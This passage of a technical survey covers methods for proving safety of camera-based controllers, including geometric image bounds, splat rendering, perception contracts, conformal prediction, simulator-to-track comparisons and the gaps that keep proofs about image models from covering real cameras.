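An interval image is a box that bounds each pixel separately, so it discards the dependencies between pixels. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) retains some of these dependencies by bounding each pixel with linear functions of the quantities that determine how the scene moves.

One method treats the picture as a stack of cut-out shapes on a background. In the Acrobot task, two linked arms swing from a fixed point. The first arm, r pixels long, turns by an angle θ₁, which puts its end at (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁). The second arm turns by θ₂ and shifts with the end of the first. Each arm therefore has its own transformation, whereas earlier methods of this kind applied a single rotation or shift to the whole image.

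For every pixel of every shape, an existing tool called DeepG finds a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on the pixel's value in terms of the angles and shifts. In the eight-pixel camera, when the edge lies between p = 3 and p = 5, the fourth pixel is at least (p − 3)/2 and the fifth is at most (p − 3)/2, so the fifth minus the fourth is never positive. This removes the false alarm from the earlier example without splitting the range of p.

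The shapes then have to be put back together. Each has a mask α that is 1 where the shape covers a pixel, 0 where it doesn't, and in between along its border. Laying one shape over a background gives

pixel = α × shape + (1 − α) × background

Since α and the shape's colour both depend on the state, this contains products of uncertain quantities. Estornell and colleagues bound these products with CROWN, the method underlying α,β-CROWN, then propagate the bounds through the controller and the equations of motion to bound the next set of states.

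They tested the method on Acrobot, a pendulum, and the cart and pole, with colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels, or 30,000 values. Bounding all the images from one set of states took between 4 and 26 seconds at that size. For the cart and pole, the time rose from 2.5 seconds at 10 × 10 pixels to 17 seconds at 100 × 100, a sevenfold increase for a hundred times as many pixels.

The result is a guaranteed reachable set for several steps rather than a proof of a particular safety requirement. The sets widened with every step, especially for Acrobot's second arm. They were also somewhat looser for the largest images, but each image size had its own controller, so Estornell and colleagues couldn't tell whether the image size or the controller's behaviour caused this.

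These tasks suit the method because their graphics are flat shapes that slide and rotate. On a road, an approaching car reveals a different side, which no rotation or shift of a flat shape can reproduce. The method also needs someone to divide the scene into parts, which is why the paper describes it as best suited to simulations.

### Bounding scenes reconstructed from photographs

All the scenes so far were drawn by hand or assembled from simple models. Computer graphics methods can now also build a scene automatically from photographs of a real place. One method represents the scene as a cloud of Gaussian splats, which are soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. Another, the neural radiance field (NeRF), trains a network to give the colour and density at every point in space. In both cases, a known procedure then computes the image for any camera position.

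Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, bound every step of that procedure over a continuous range of camera positions and of changes to the scene. For splats, the renderer places each blob in the picture, calculates how opaque it is at a given pixel and blends the blobs from front to back:

colour = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂(1 − a₁) + c₃a₃(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) + …

Here c₁ and a₁ are the colour and opacity of the nearest blob, c₂ and a₂ those of the next, and so on. The factor 1 − a₁ is the share of light that passes through the nearest blob.

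Bounding each term of this formula separately can give too wide a range for the pixel. Suppose a white blob with an opacity a₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 lies in front of a fully opaque white one, and white counts as 1. The pixel is a₁ + (1 − a₁) = 1 whatever a₁ is. But each term on its own ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, so a verifier that treats them separately computes a range of 0.8 to 1.2 for the pixel. Ji and colleagues instead use piecewise linear bounds, which preserve much of the connection between such terms.

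They developed special bounds for three of the operations because standard verification tools don't support them. The first is the running product in the blending formula. The second is sorting the blobs, which is needed because their order can change as the camera moves. The third is inverting the matrix that describes a blob's shape in the picture, which the opacity calculation requires.

The inverse is difficult because a small change in a matrix can change its inverse a lot. *Abstract Rendering* (2025), a first paper on the method, replaces the inverse with a Taylor expansion around the middle of the range and bounds what the expansion omits. For ordinary numbers, this means replacing 1/x near x = 2 with the line 1/2 − (x − 2)/4. Between x = 1.8 and x = 2.2, the line is at most 0.006 below 1/x, so adding 0.006 to the line gives a safe upper bound.

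That paper reports results on scenes with more than 750,000 Gaussians and on camera movements that include rotation, which AirVerif and CamVerif exclude. Its method was also 2 to 14 times faster than the earlier method for computing such bounds in scenes made of triangles.

The output is a set of constraints that every possible picture satisfies, which a verifier such as CROWN can process further. The project page for *Abstract Rendering* gives the example of proving that a ResNet image classifier still recognises an aeroplane or a car while the camera moves within a certain range. Ji and colleagues describe this as an open-loop problem. Their network returns a label or an estimate of the camera's position, and no controller uses the result to move the camera. Closing the loop would mean repeating the calculation for each new set of positions, with the usual growth in error from step to step.

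### What someone has to add to the scene

Unlike the learned generators, an explicit geometric model provides a proven connection between a cell of states and all the images that belong to it. The connection is proven only for the scene as modelled. In NNLander-VeriF, that scene is a pair of lines without grass, sky or sensor noise. In AirVerif and CamVerif, it consists of triangles that cast no shadows and whose fixed colours do not change with the lighting.

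Some of the missing effects also follow simple rules, so an analyst can add them. A shadow is another projection, along the sun's rays instead of towards the camera, so dark triangles on the ground could represent it. Fog blends each colour with grey according to distance, which adds one parameter. But every addition makes the bounds harder to compute. For example, AirVerif's inequalities require corners to be fixed points of the scene, but the corners of a taxiing aircraft's shadow move with the aircraft.

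Texture takes more computation. If colour can only vary smoothly across a triangle, each crack and tyre mark needs its own triangles, and the number of edges is already what limits AirVerif. A splat scene already has texture because it is fitted to photographs, but it also includes the shadows in those photographs, which stay in place when the sun moves. The fit is also learned, so the proof no longer covers errors in the reconstruction, although the camera geometry remains explicit.

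Effects such as raindrops on the lens or glare from a wet surface are much harder to put into a formula that a verifier can bound. The analyst can also include only the effects they think of. In the simulator, the aircraft's own shadow misled TaxiNet. If a hand-built scene had left out that shadow, a proof could have been valid for the scene without covering this failure.

Omissions of this kind are easier to find than those of a trained generator, because anyone can read the list of objects in a scene file. Keeping the list complete is most realistic in a place that seldom changes, such as the warehouse in CamVerif's tests, where a robot follows a yellow line on the floor. On a public road, the list becomes outdated whenever a new object appears, such as a parked van.

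## Replacing the perception network with a bound on its error

With either an image generator or a geometric model, the verifier must still analyze a network that takes an image as input. But the taxiing aircraft's steering law uses only the two numbers that the network outputs, so an analyst can treat the camera and the network as a single block that maps the true state to an estimate. The analyst can then describe this block by how large the estimate's error can be.

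A perception error bound limits how far the network's estimates can be from the true values. The simplest kind is a single number, such as a maximum error of half a metre in the estimated offset. A more detailed kind is a map M that gives a set M(s) of possible estimates for each state s. The verifier lets the controller act on any estimate in M(s) and computes all the states that can follow. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the condition under which this is sound. If M(s) contains every estimate that the real camera and network can produce in state s, under all the conditions considered, then a safety proof for the loop with M also holds for the real loop.

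The calculation contains no image, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network. Light and shadow aren't needed as separate variables either, because they affect the aircraft only by changing the estimate. The hard part is showing that M(s) contains every estimate.

### How far a bounded error can push the aircraft

An invented aircraft with a single state variable shows how the calculation works. At each step, its controller removes a fifth of the estimated offset. If the true offset is p and the estimate is wrong by e, the next offset is

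p′ = p − 0.2(p + e) = 0.8p − 0.2e

Suppose e is never larger than 0.5 m in either direction. The next offset is then at most 0.8 times the current one plus 0.1 m. An aircraft that starts at 8 m is within 6.5 m after one step, 5.3 m after two and 4.34 m after three. After t steps, the bound is

0.5 + 7.5 × 0.8^t

which is about 1.3 m after ten steps. It approaches 0.5 m but never goes below it. At an offset of 0.5 m, the network may report 0, and the controller then does nothing.

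In the eight-pixel example, the verifier stored the state and the estimate as separate ranges, and the computed range grew by half at every step. Here the equation p̂ = p + e relates the estimate to the state, so the computed range shrinks.

The bound is exact for a network that always underestimates the offset by half a metre. If errors of the same size alternate in sign from one image to the next, the aircraft ends up within 6 centimetres of the centreline. The proof can't use this, because the error bound doesn't describe how successive errors are related.

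An engineer can also start from a requirement and calculate the largest perception error that still meets it. Suppose the aircraft has to be within 1.5 m of the centreline ten steps after starting at 8 m. If the largest error is E, the bound after ten steps is E + (8 − E) × 0.8^10, which is at most 1.5 m when E is at most about 0.72 m. If the aircraft starts within 1.5 m and only has to stay there, E can be as large as 1.5 m.

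A single number for all positions is still stricter than necessary. The next offset stays within 1.5 m whenever e lies between 4p − 7.5 and 4p + 7.5, so the tolerance depends on where the aircraft is:

| True offset | Errors that keep the next offset within 1.5 m |
|---|---|
| 0 m | −7.5 to 7.5 m |
| 1 m | −3.5 to 11.5 m |
| 1.5 m | −1.5 to 13.5 m |

At the edge, the dangerous error is underestimating the distance from the centreline by more than 1.5 m, which puts the aircraft's estimated position on the other side. A large overestimate only makes the controller steer back harder.

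For systems with finitely many states, a program can derive such conditions automatically. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that first assumes the network could output any estimate, then computes the weakest condition on the sequence of estimates that keeps the system safe. Engineers can use this condition as a requirement when they train the network.

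### Building the set of estimates from the safety requirement

Hsieh and colleagues work backwards in this way for a simulated electric car that keeps to its lane. Its perception network, LaneNet, takes colour images of 512 × 256 pixels, or 393,216 values, and the software around it returns the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading relative to the lane. The researchers divide the states into 40 to 160 parts and construct M for each part in two stages.

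They first fit a linear formula to data to predict the network's typical estimate from the true values. This captures any systematic bias, such as a tendency to report positions too far to the left. They then centre a ball on the predicted estimate and use an optimisation program to compute how large the ball can be before it includes an estimate that would make the controller break the safety requirement.

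The loop with M is safe by construction. Hsieh and colleagues also checked this on the controller's C code with the program CBMC. They could not prove that LaneNet's estimates always fall inside the balls, so they measured the share that do, which they call precision. With at least 300 images per part of the state space, the true precision is at most 0.062 below the measured one, with 90% confidence. In some parts, precision was above 90%.

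A precision of 90% does not mean the car is safe 90% of the time. An estimate outside the ball may still be harmless, because the ball touches the nearest dangerous estimate in only one direction. But a car processes many images in a row. If each image's estimate had an independent 90% chance of falling inside the ball, the first 20 would all fall inside only 12% of the time.

Precision was lowest where the car was safest, in the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead, because the requirement was that the car's combined error in position and heading never grow. For the invented aircraft, the same rule would be that p′ is never further from the centreline than p. When the aircraft is 10 centimetres from the line, an underestimate of more than 10 centimetres is enough to break the rule.

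*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) relaxes this rule, letting the combined error grow as long as it stays below a threshold. It also replaces the balls with logical formulas, which can describe sets of any shape. A perception contract is a formula relating true values to estimated ones. If a true value and its estimate satisfy the formula, acting on the estimate preserves the requirement.

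Their program finds a contract by trial and correction:

1. A learning algorithm proposes a formula that accepts all the recorded pairs of true and estimated values that are known to be safe.
2. A solver searches for a pair that the formula accepts but that would break the requirement.
3. If the solver finds one, the learner adds it as a counterexample and proposes a new formula.

The researchers recorded 24,144 images of simulated roads and divided the states into 40 regions. Under the relaxed rule, LaneNet made no dangerous error on the recorded images in 30 regions. When the car's speed could be anything from 2.5 to 3 m/s, the program found contracts for all 40 regions. In the ten regions where LaneNet had made dangerous errors, however, the contracts had to exclude some of its actual estimates, so they describe a better network than LaneNet.

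In the 30 safe regions, the contracts contained practically all of the safe estimates, while the balls contained 95% on average and 64% in the worst region. Computing a contract took about a minute and a half per region, compared with five seconds for a ball.

The proof has two gaps. The first comes from the solver software, which sometimes returned only counterexamples that the formula already excluded. Astorga and colleagues then accepted the contract, although they note that this is technically not a proof. The second gap is more fundamental, because proving that the network satisfies its contract would again require knowing which images belong to which state, so nobody can do it. The researchers instead tested the contracts on 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. In the safe regions, the contracts correctly distinguished safe from dangerous estimates 99.9% of the time.

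A contract can also expose mistakes that happen to do no harm during a test. In one image, LaneNet detected two lanes on a three-lane road, so the system misidentified the car's lane and did not steer back. The car still met the requirement at low speed but violated it at higher speed. The estimate violates the contract in both cases, because the contract has to hold for every permitted speed.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) has since applied contracts to automatic aircraft landing. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends them from staying safe to converging on a target. The method requires a measure of distance from the target to keep falling for every estimate the contract allows. For the invented aircraft, the offset can serve as this measure only beyond 0.5 m, because closer in, an error of half a metre can push the aircraft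 outward. Mitra and colleagues also describe using contracts to find the conditions in which a system is safe. If the analysis fails for a wide range of light and sun angles, the analyst narrows the range and tries again.

### Measuring the errors instead

An engineer can also derive a bound from measured errors, but then has to infer the network's errors on states and images that nobody has tested.

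Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, bound the perception error using smoothness and dense sampling. Suppose an engineer measures the error at offsets half a metre apart and never finds more than 0.3 m, and that the error changes by at most 0.4 m for each metre the aircraft moves. Every offset is within 0.25 m of a measured one, so the error is at most 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4 m everywhere. Dean and colleagues then design a controller that tolerates errors up to this bound, instead of verifying an existing controller. They say this is the first such guarantee for vision-based control that they know of.

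The 0.4 in this example is the weak point because it depends on the unknown camera map. When a painted strip or a shadow enters the picture, the estimate can jump within a few centimetres. *VISION-SLS* (2026) notes that many existing control methods with guarantees are also restricted to simple linear systems or design the estimator and the controller separately, which rules out a robot that moves to see better.

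Păsăreanu and colleagues used error rates instead of a maximum error for the Boeing taxiing aircraft. According to Mitra and colleagues, the team sorted the states into classes and counted how often the network confuses one class with another on a representative set of images. These frequencies become the probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one and on chance. A program such as PRISM then computes the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway.

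In a model with invented numbers, the aircraft is at the centre of the taxiway, at the side or off it. At the centre, the network is right 95% of the time, and an error sends the aircraft to the side. At the side, a correct estimate brings it back to the centre, but 10% of the time the network outputs "centre" and the aircraft rolls off. Starting from the centre, the aircraft leaves the taxiway within 30 images with a probability of about 13%. A worst-case analysis of the same model would show only that the aircraft may leave, because two errors in a row are possible.

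But this model treats each error as independent, whereas a shadow that causes one error usually causes the next one too. Suppose the network errs at the side of the taxiway 10% of the time over all the test images, but 50% of the time in the lighting that caused the first error. The probability of leaving the taxiway within 30 images then rises to about 51%. The model's states would have to include the lighting to represent this.

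The measured frequencies are uncertain, so Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals as well as single probabilities. They also used checks on the network's behaviour to filter out suspicious images while the system runs.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets an error bound by ranking measured errors. An engineer collects N errors, called the calibration sample, and sorts them from smallest to largest. If a new error arises in the same way as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. With 19 calibration errors, the new error has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, so the largest calibration error bounds it with a probability of at least 95%.

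With more data, the bound can ignore a few outliers. The general rule is to take the error whose rank is

(N + 1) × (1 − miss rate), rounded up

For 99 errors and a miss rate of 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest error. With only 18 errors and the same miss rate, it would have to be the 19th smallest, so there is no finite bound. The method requires no knowledge of the network or assumptions about the shape of the error distribution, but the guarantee no longer holds when conditions differ from those of the calibration sample.

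In a closed loop, the bound must hold for every image of a run. The simplest way to ensure this is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. To be 95% sure over 50 steps, an engineer can allow a miss rate of 5%/50 = 0.1% at each step. The rule then needs at least 999 calibration errors per step, and these must come from separate runs because images from the same run are not independent. With exactly 999 runs, the bound at each step is the largest error any run had at that step, so one badly blurred image can determine it.

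Using only the largest error from each run avoids the sum over steps, so 19 runs are enough for a 95% bound. But the same bound then applies throughout the run, including the easy stretches.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, December 2025) offers a compromise. It divides the states into a few regions and records the largest error of each run within each region, so the union bound sums over regions instead of time steps. If seven regions share the allowed miss rate equally, each gets 0.71%, which requires at least 139 runs.

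Separate bounds help because errors depend on the state. For example, images blur at high speed, and distance sensors misread certain corners. Suppose the invented aircraft's perception error is at most 0.2 m within 2 m of the centreline and at most 0.5 m farther out. With a single bound of 0.5 m, the offset after 20 steps could still be 0.59 m. With a bound for each region, the aircraft is certain to be in the inner region after eight steps and within 0.31 m of the centreline after 20.

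A search program chooses the borders of the regions and how to divide the 5% among them, favouring bounds that are tight early in the run and in regions the vehicle visits often. The tool Verisig then computes the reachable sets, treating the estimate as the true value plus any error within the region's bound. With a probability of at least 95%, a random run stays within these sets from start to finish.

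### Results for a mountain car and a racing car

The method's two test systems sense their surroundings differently. The mountain car is a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from a greyscale image of 400 × 600 pixels, which the researchers blurred to make the task harder. The racing car is a simulated one-tenth-scale car that turns a corner between walls. It uses 21 distance readings from a laser scanner instead of an image, so its results show how the method performs with more state variables, but not with more pixels.

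Geng and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs of each system and used half for calibration and half for testing. They compared their bounds with an earlier method that fits a separate bound to each time step:

| System | Bounds | Total size of the reachable sets | Smallest distance from a wall | Test runs within the bounds | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 7 regions | 4.36 | | 95.2% | 256 |
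| Mountain car | 2 regions | 9.85 | | 95.1% | 116 |
| Mountain car | Per time step | 5.51 | | 94.2% | 48 |
| Racing car | 9 regions | 2.46 m² | 20.95 cm | 97.5% | 213 |
| Racing car | Per time step | 2.47 m² | 19.82 cm | 94.6% | 196 |

For the mountain car, the size is the sum of the widths of the position ranges over 90 steps. Using seven regions makes it about a fifth smaller than using bounds per time step, but using two regions makes it much larger than either. Seven regions also take five times as long, because a reachable set that crosses the border between two regions has to be followed separately in each. For the racing car, the size falls by only about half a percent.

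The racing car's computation takes long for a different reason. Its controller always steers fully left or fully right, so whenever the sign of the estimate is uncertain, the verifier has to follow both choices. Geng and colleagues therefore merge similar branches. Allowing at most 25 branches at a time cuts the computation to 49 hours but reduces the proven distance from the wall to 9 cm. With at most 100 branches, the computation takes 109 hours and the proven distance is the same as with 300.

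An engineer could also bound the crash rate directly from the calibration runs, since each is a complete run of the closed loop. If none of 2,000 runs crashes, the 3/N rule puts the crash rate below 0.15% with 95% confidence. That is a stronger claim about crashes than a proof that covers 95% of runs, and it needs no verifier. The reachable sets add information about where the car can go and how much room it has left.

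### Controllers that return no estimate

An end-to-end controller turns the image directly into an action, so there is no state estimate whose error could be bounded. *Bridging Dimensions*, the 2023 paper by Geng and colleagues, replaces such a controller with one or more small networks that take the true state as input. These networks learn to imitate the image controller from recordings of its actions and the true states. The training also limits how sharply their outputs change with their inputs, which makes their reachable sets tighter. One small network may not imitate the image controller well everywhere, so the method can train several for different sets of starting states.

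The tool POLAR computes the reachable sets of the loop with each stand-in. These sets don't yet apply to the image controller, because the stand-in doesn't behave identically to it. Conformal prediction bounds the difference in one of two ways.

Researchers can start the loop with the image controller and the loop with its stand-in from the same state, then measure the largest distance between the two runs. Suppose this distance is at most 0.2 m with 95% probability. If the stand-in's reachable set at some step runs from −0.3 to 0.4 m, the set for the image controller runs from −0.5 to 0.6 m. The enlargement is the same at every step and does not accumulate.

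Alternatively, they can measure how much the two controllers' actions differ and add this difference to the action at every step of the reachability analysis. For the invented aircraft, the stand-in's action would be −0.2p. If the image controller's action differs from this by up to 0.1 m, the next offset is at most 0.1 m more than 0.8 times the current one. This is the same recursion as for an estimate with an error of 0.5 m, so the offset again settles within 0.5 m.

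Geng and colleagues applied both versions to a pendulum, the mountain car, and the cart and pole. The approach assumes that each state has exactly one image, although they tested how sensitive it is to noise in the state used to draw the image. It also needs the true state for every training image, which an engineer can get on a test track with extra position sensors.

### Correcting the estimate while driving

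A contract relates the estimate to the true state, which is unknown while the vehicle is moving. To use the contract, the controller therefore needs the reverse map, from an estimate to the states that could have produced it. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) proposed learning this map from pairs of estimated and true values.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, posted September 2026) uses the reverse map to correct the estimate. A network returns a set of possible true states, and the controller acts as if the vehicle were in the riskiest of them. If the car ahead appears to be 20 metres away but could be anywhere from 15 to 24, the controller brakes as if it were 15 metres away.

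They prove that this preserves safety under three conditions. The true state must always be in the set, the controller must be safe when it knows the true state, and an action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The last condition is natural for following another car, since braking hard enough for a 15-metre gap is also enough for a 24-metre gap. It is less natural for keeping to a lane, because a car near the left edge and a car near the right edge need opposite steering. If the set includes both states, their risk can't be ranked by distance from the centre alone.

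The tests combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers in CARLA. All 54 combinations were safe when the controllers received the true values. With estimates from LaneNet and the object detector YOLOv8, only the nine combinations in clear weather were safe. The car crashed or left its lane in the other 45, which had varying amounts of fog and rain. The correction made 33 of these safe and lengthened the drives by only 2.8% on average.

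In the 12 combinations that remained unsafe, the true state had fallen outside the predicted set, according to the logs. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but the proof holds only if it always does. Miao and colleagues expect any method that learns the set from data to have the same problem.

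## Whether a proof about the model holds for the real camera

A proof that uses an image model also needs a set that always contains the true value, in this case the real image. For every state s that the loop can enter and every surrounding condition ξ that can occur, the real image must be one that the model can also produce for that state:

h(s, ξ) ∈ g(s, Z)

The symbol ∈ means "is a member of", and g(s, Z) is the set of all images that the generator can produce for s from latent values in the permitted set Z.

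If the condition holds, the proof transfers one step at a time. Suppose the real aircraft is in a state that the verifier has marked as reachable. Its camera records an image that the generator can also draw for that state, so the verifier has already considered the resulting steering angle and marked the state it leads to. The same reasoning then applies to the next picture. (The equations of motion also have to be right, as they do for a controller without a camera.)

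This argument still works if a generated image differs from the real one but the controller takes the same action on both. For example, a generator can blur the grass beside the runway without invalidating the proof if the grass doesn't affect the controller's actions. But this weaker condition also has to hold for every real image, and an engineer has to check it again whenever the controller changes.

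Taken literally, the stronger condition fails for nearly every photograph. The runway generator has four inputs, so its images form a set of at most four dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. A camera with a little noise in every pixel will almost never record an image that lies exactly in that set. Katz and colleagues consider an exact match unlikely too, so their recall measure uses the distance to the nearest generated image. To be usable, the condition has to allow some distance between the real image and a generated one.

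Sampling can't establish that version either. Suppose an engineer takes 10,000 random photographs on a real runway, measures the aircraft's true position for each, and finds that every photograph is close enough to a modelled image. By the 3/N rule, up to 3 in 10,000 images could still lie outside the model. An aircraft that takes one picture a second could then take such a picture about once an hour. This estimate applies only to the conditions in which the engineer took the photographs, so it doesn't cover snow if it never snowed while the engineer was taking them.

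### How a real image falls outside the model

The model may lack a parameter for something that affects the real camera's images. Katz and colleagues collected their training images along 200 metres of a single runway, starting about 300 metres from its beginning, and left other weather and times of day to future work. No setting of the generator's two latents is likely to produce rain or a runway crossing, because the training images contained neither.

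A model may also include a parameter but give it too narrow a range. In the colour world model for the braking car, the sun's altitude runs from 0 to 90 degrees, so the proof excludes dusk, when the sun is a few degrees below the horizon and the road is still partly lit. Widening the range would require training the generator on images from dusk, and the verifier would have more to cover.

Finally, the generator may produce the wrong image even when the parameters are right. Akinwande and colleagues observe that the GANs for the braking car reproduce the average brightness of the road scene but lose its structure. Their own world model does better, but its fidelity score measures only how closely it matches CARLA, which itself differs from a real road. They state that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate [the generator] to the camera it replaces".

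### Allowing for a distance between the images

One fix is to bound the difference between real and modelled images. Suppose that every real image lies within a distance r of some modelled image for the same state, and that the perception network's output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two images. Then the network's estimates from the real image and that modelled image differ by at most L·r. The verifier can widen every range of estimates by this amount, and if the proof still succeeds, it holds for the real camera.

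The difficulty is the size of L·r. As an invented example, take a network for the 8 × 16 runway images with three layers, each of which can stretch the distance between two inputs by up to a factor of 4. Multiplying the factors gives L = 64 metres per unit of distance. Take r = 0.5, which is optimistic because the distilled runway generator's typical error of 0.041 per pixel already gives 0.041 × √128 ≈ 0.46 over 128 pixels.

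L·r is then 32 metres, but the runway is 20 metres wide. For an aircraft on the centreline, the verifier has to allow for estimates far beyond both edges, so it can't rule out any steering angle and proves nothing. The invented aircraft with one state variable could tolerate an error of 1.5 metres. To meet that limit with L = 64, r would have to be about 0.023, an average error per pixel of half a brightness step out of 255.

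A better value of L helps, since multiplying the layers' factors assumes every layer stretches the same difference as much as it can. But L can't be arbitrarily small if the network is accurate. Suppose that moving the aircraft sideways by 1 metre changes the image by a distance of 0.5. An accurate network has to change its estimate by 1 metre, so L is at least 2, and L·r is at least 1 metre when r is 0.5 or more. An image error as large as the change caused by a real movement can shift the network's estimate as much as that movement would.

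The verifier can avoid L by surrounding each generated image with a small ball of noise and bounding the network's output over the whole region. This bound is usually tighter because it uses the network's behaviour near those images instead of a worst case over all of pixel space. The method still requires r, which is a maximum over a set that includes images nobody has taken, so the largest distance in a test set is only a lower bound on r.

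### Why average scores don't supply the bound

Fidelity scores are averages, and an average can stay low while a few images are badly wrong. If 999 images have an error of 0.04 and one, with an unexpected shadow, has an error of 0.5, the average rises by less than 0.001. The same happens within an image. An error of 0.041 on the runway could mean that all 128 pixels are slightly off, or that 127 are perfect and one is wrong by almost half the range from black to white. If that pixel shows the centreline, the second case is much more dangerous.

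Recall is closer to what the proof needs, because Katz and colleagues compute a distance for each image separately. They then choose a maximum distance and report the share of training images within it. A share below 100% leaves some images uncovered, and even 100% would cover only the images used to train the generator. For the distilled generator, the worst training image differed from its nearest match by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. Even a slight shift could matter, because the network presumably uses the angle of such lines to estimate the heading.

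A conformal bound has a different weakness, since its guarantee no longer applies when conditions change. Suppose 5% of the calibration images show rain and the bound allows a miss rate of 5%. The bound could then fail on every rainy image and still stay within the allowed miss rate overall, but it would fail constantly during a week of rain.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives less dramatic reasons for such a shift, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how operators behave. It concludes that conformal guarantees don't strictly hold once a robot is in use. Mitra and colleagues similarly consider perception contracts and error rates derived from recorded data valid only within a narrow range of operating conditions. They add that labelled data is plentiful in simulation but expensive in the real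 world, so engineers tend to lack the real-world data they most need.

### From the simulator to a test track

The most direct evidence comes from running the same tests in simulation and at a real test site. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, scanned part of a test site in Concord, California, and rebuilt it in a simulator. Their car, a Lincoln running the self-driving software Apollo 3.5, turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The tests varied three parameters: when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The centre of the car had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian.

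About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases broke this rule. The researchers picked seven cases and ran each several times on the track with a dummy on a motorised platform:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with safe cases all around | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The car hit the dummy in one of the five unsafe runs in the first row. Of the 15 runs of cases that were safe in simulation, 14 (93.3%) were also safe on the track. Both simulated failures recurred at least once on the track, which supports using simulation to decide what to test there. But with so few runs, five unsafe runs out of eight would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 90%, even if the runs were independent.

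The second row matters most for a proof, because relying on a proof about the model means assuming that what is safe in the model is safe in reality. In that row's exception, the simulated car kept 5.85 metres away from the pedestrian, but the real car came within 1.94 metres in one of three runs of the same case.

These tests also provide little evidence about cameras, because Apollo detected obstacles with a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Fremont and colleagues attribute the collision to perception, since the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. They attribute four of the other five unsafe runs to planning, with Apollo typically switching back and forth between yielding and overtaking, and one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk.

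They then tried an approach similar to the distance bound, but compared the car's paths instead of its images. For four track runs, they repeated the simulation with the actual timings and measured the Skorokhod distance between the real path and the simulated ones. This distance is the largest deviation at any moment, counting a metre in space the same as a second in time. A proven limit on it would let a safety guarantee carry over from simulation to the track.

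The distances ranged from 5 to 11. In simulation, even the two safest cases stayed only about 3 metres beyond the required distance, so a deviation of 5 would be enough to cancel the guarantee. A measure averaged over the whole path hid these large deviations, giving only 0.9 to 1.4 for the same runs. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator wasn't accurate enough to derive guarantees about the real car.

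### Failures in learned world models

The same question applies to learned world models, which are much larger than the generators in the proofs. Researchers working on robots that handle objects have begun to address it. Their world models produce video of what a robot's cameras would show after each action, and engineers use them to test the robot's controller, or policy, without the robot.

Ward and colleagues studied whether a world model can detect failures in recordings of a real robot. Akinwande and colleagues cite this work for the claim that failures found in world models have been shown to transfer to real systems, but Ward and colleagues did not find failures in the model and then look for them on the robot.

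*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares six policies, each in the same 90 real sessions. A world model received the first picture of each session and the policy's actions, and generated the rest as video. GPT-5 then judged whether the robot in the video had succeeded. The resulting success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones, which is strong evidence that the world model can be used to rank policies. It doesn't show that the same sessions failed in both, because errors in opposite directions cancel in a success rate. The test was also open-loop, because the generated pictures didn't affect the actions.

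In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether world models reproduce closed-loop failures. They searched a conventional simulator, RoboTwin, for pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. They then ran the same policies on 60 such pairs in seven world models. In 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%), the world model understated the difference. In one pair, turning a bottle another 20 degrees lowered a policy's success rate in RoboTwin from 100% to 0%. Four of the world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 points.

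Part of this result follows from the choice of pairs, which all have large changes. A model that guessed at random would also understate most of them. But when Zhang and colleagues repeated the runs in RoboTwin, the changes matched to within about 2 points, so the large changes were not due to chance. These figures compare two simulations, and a physical robot could differ from both.

*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports a similar bias for a physical robot arm. When a world model was trained only on successful demonstrations, 90% of its predictions for actions that had really failed looked like successes. Adding failures that researchers had confirmed by running the actions lowered this to 33% in a separate evaluation. A world model trained mostly on successes therefore tends to omit the images of failure that a safety proof most needs to cover. The runway and road generators could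 have the same gap if their training data came only from successful runs. Katz and colleagues avoided it, at least for the aircraft's position, by sampling offsets and headings evenly up to and beyond the runway's edges.

### An attacker who chooses the image

An attacker can deliberately choose a condition that the analyst forgot, whereas weather produces one only by chance. A small change may be enough. In the eight-pixel camera example, the edge is at p = 3 and the image is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Someone sticks a white strip, one pixel wide, on the wall just to the right of the edge. The camera now records 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, which is the correct image for p = 4. The generator never produces this image for p = 3, so the proof doesn't cover this case, even though the image looks normal.

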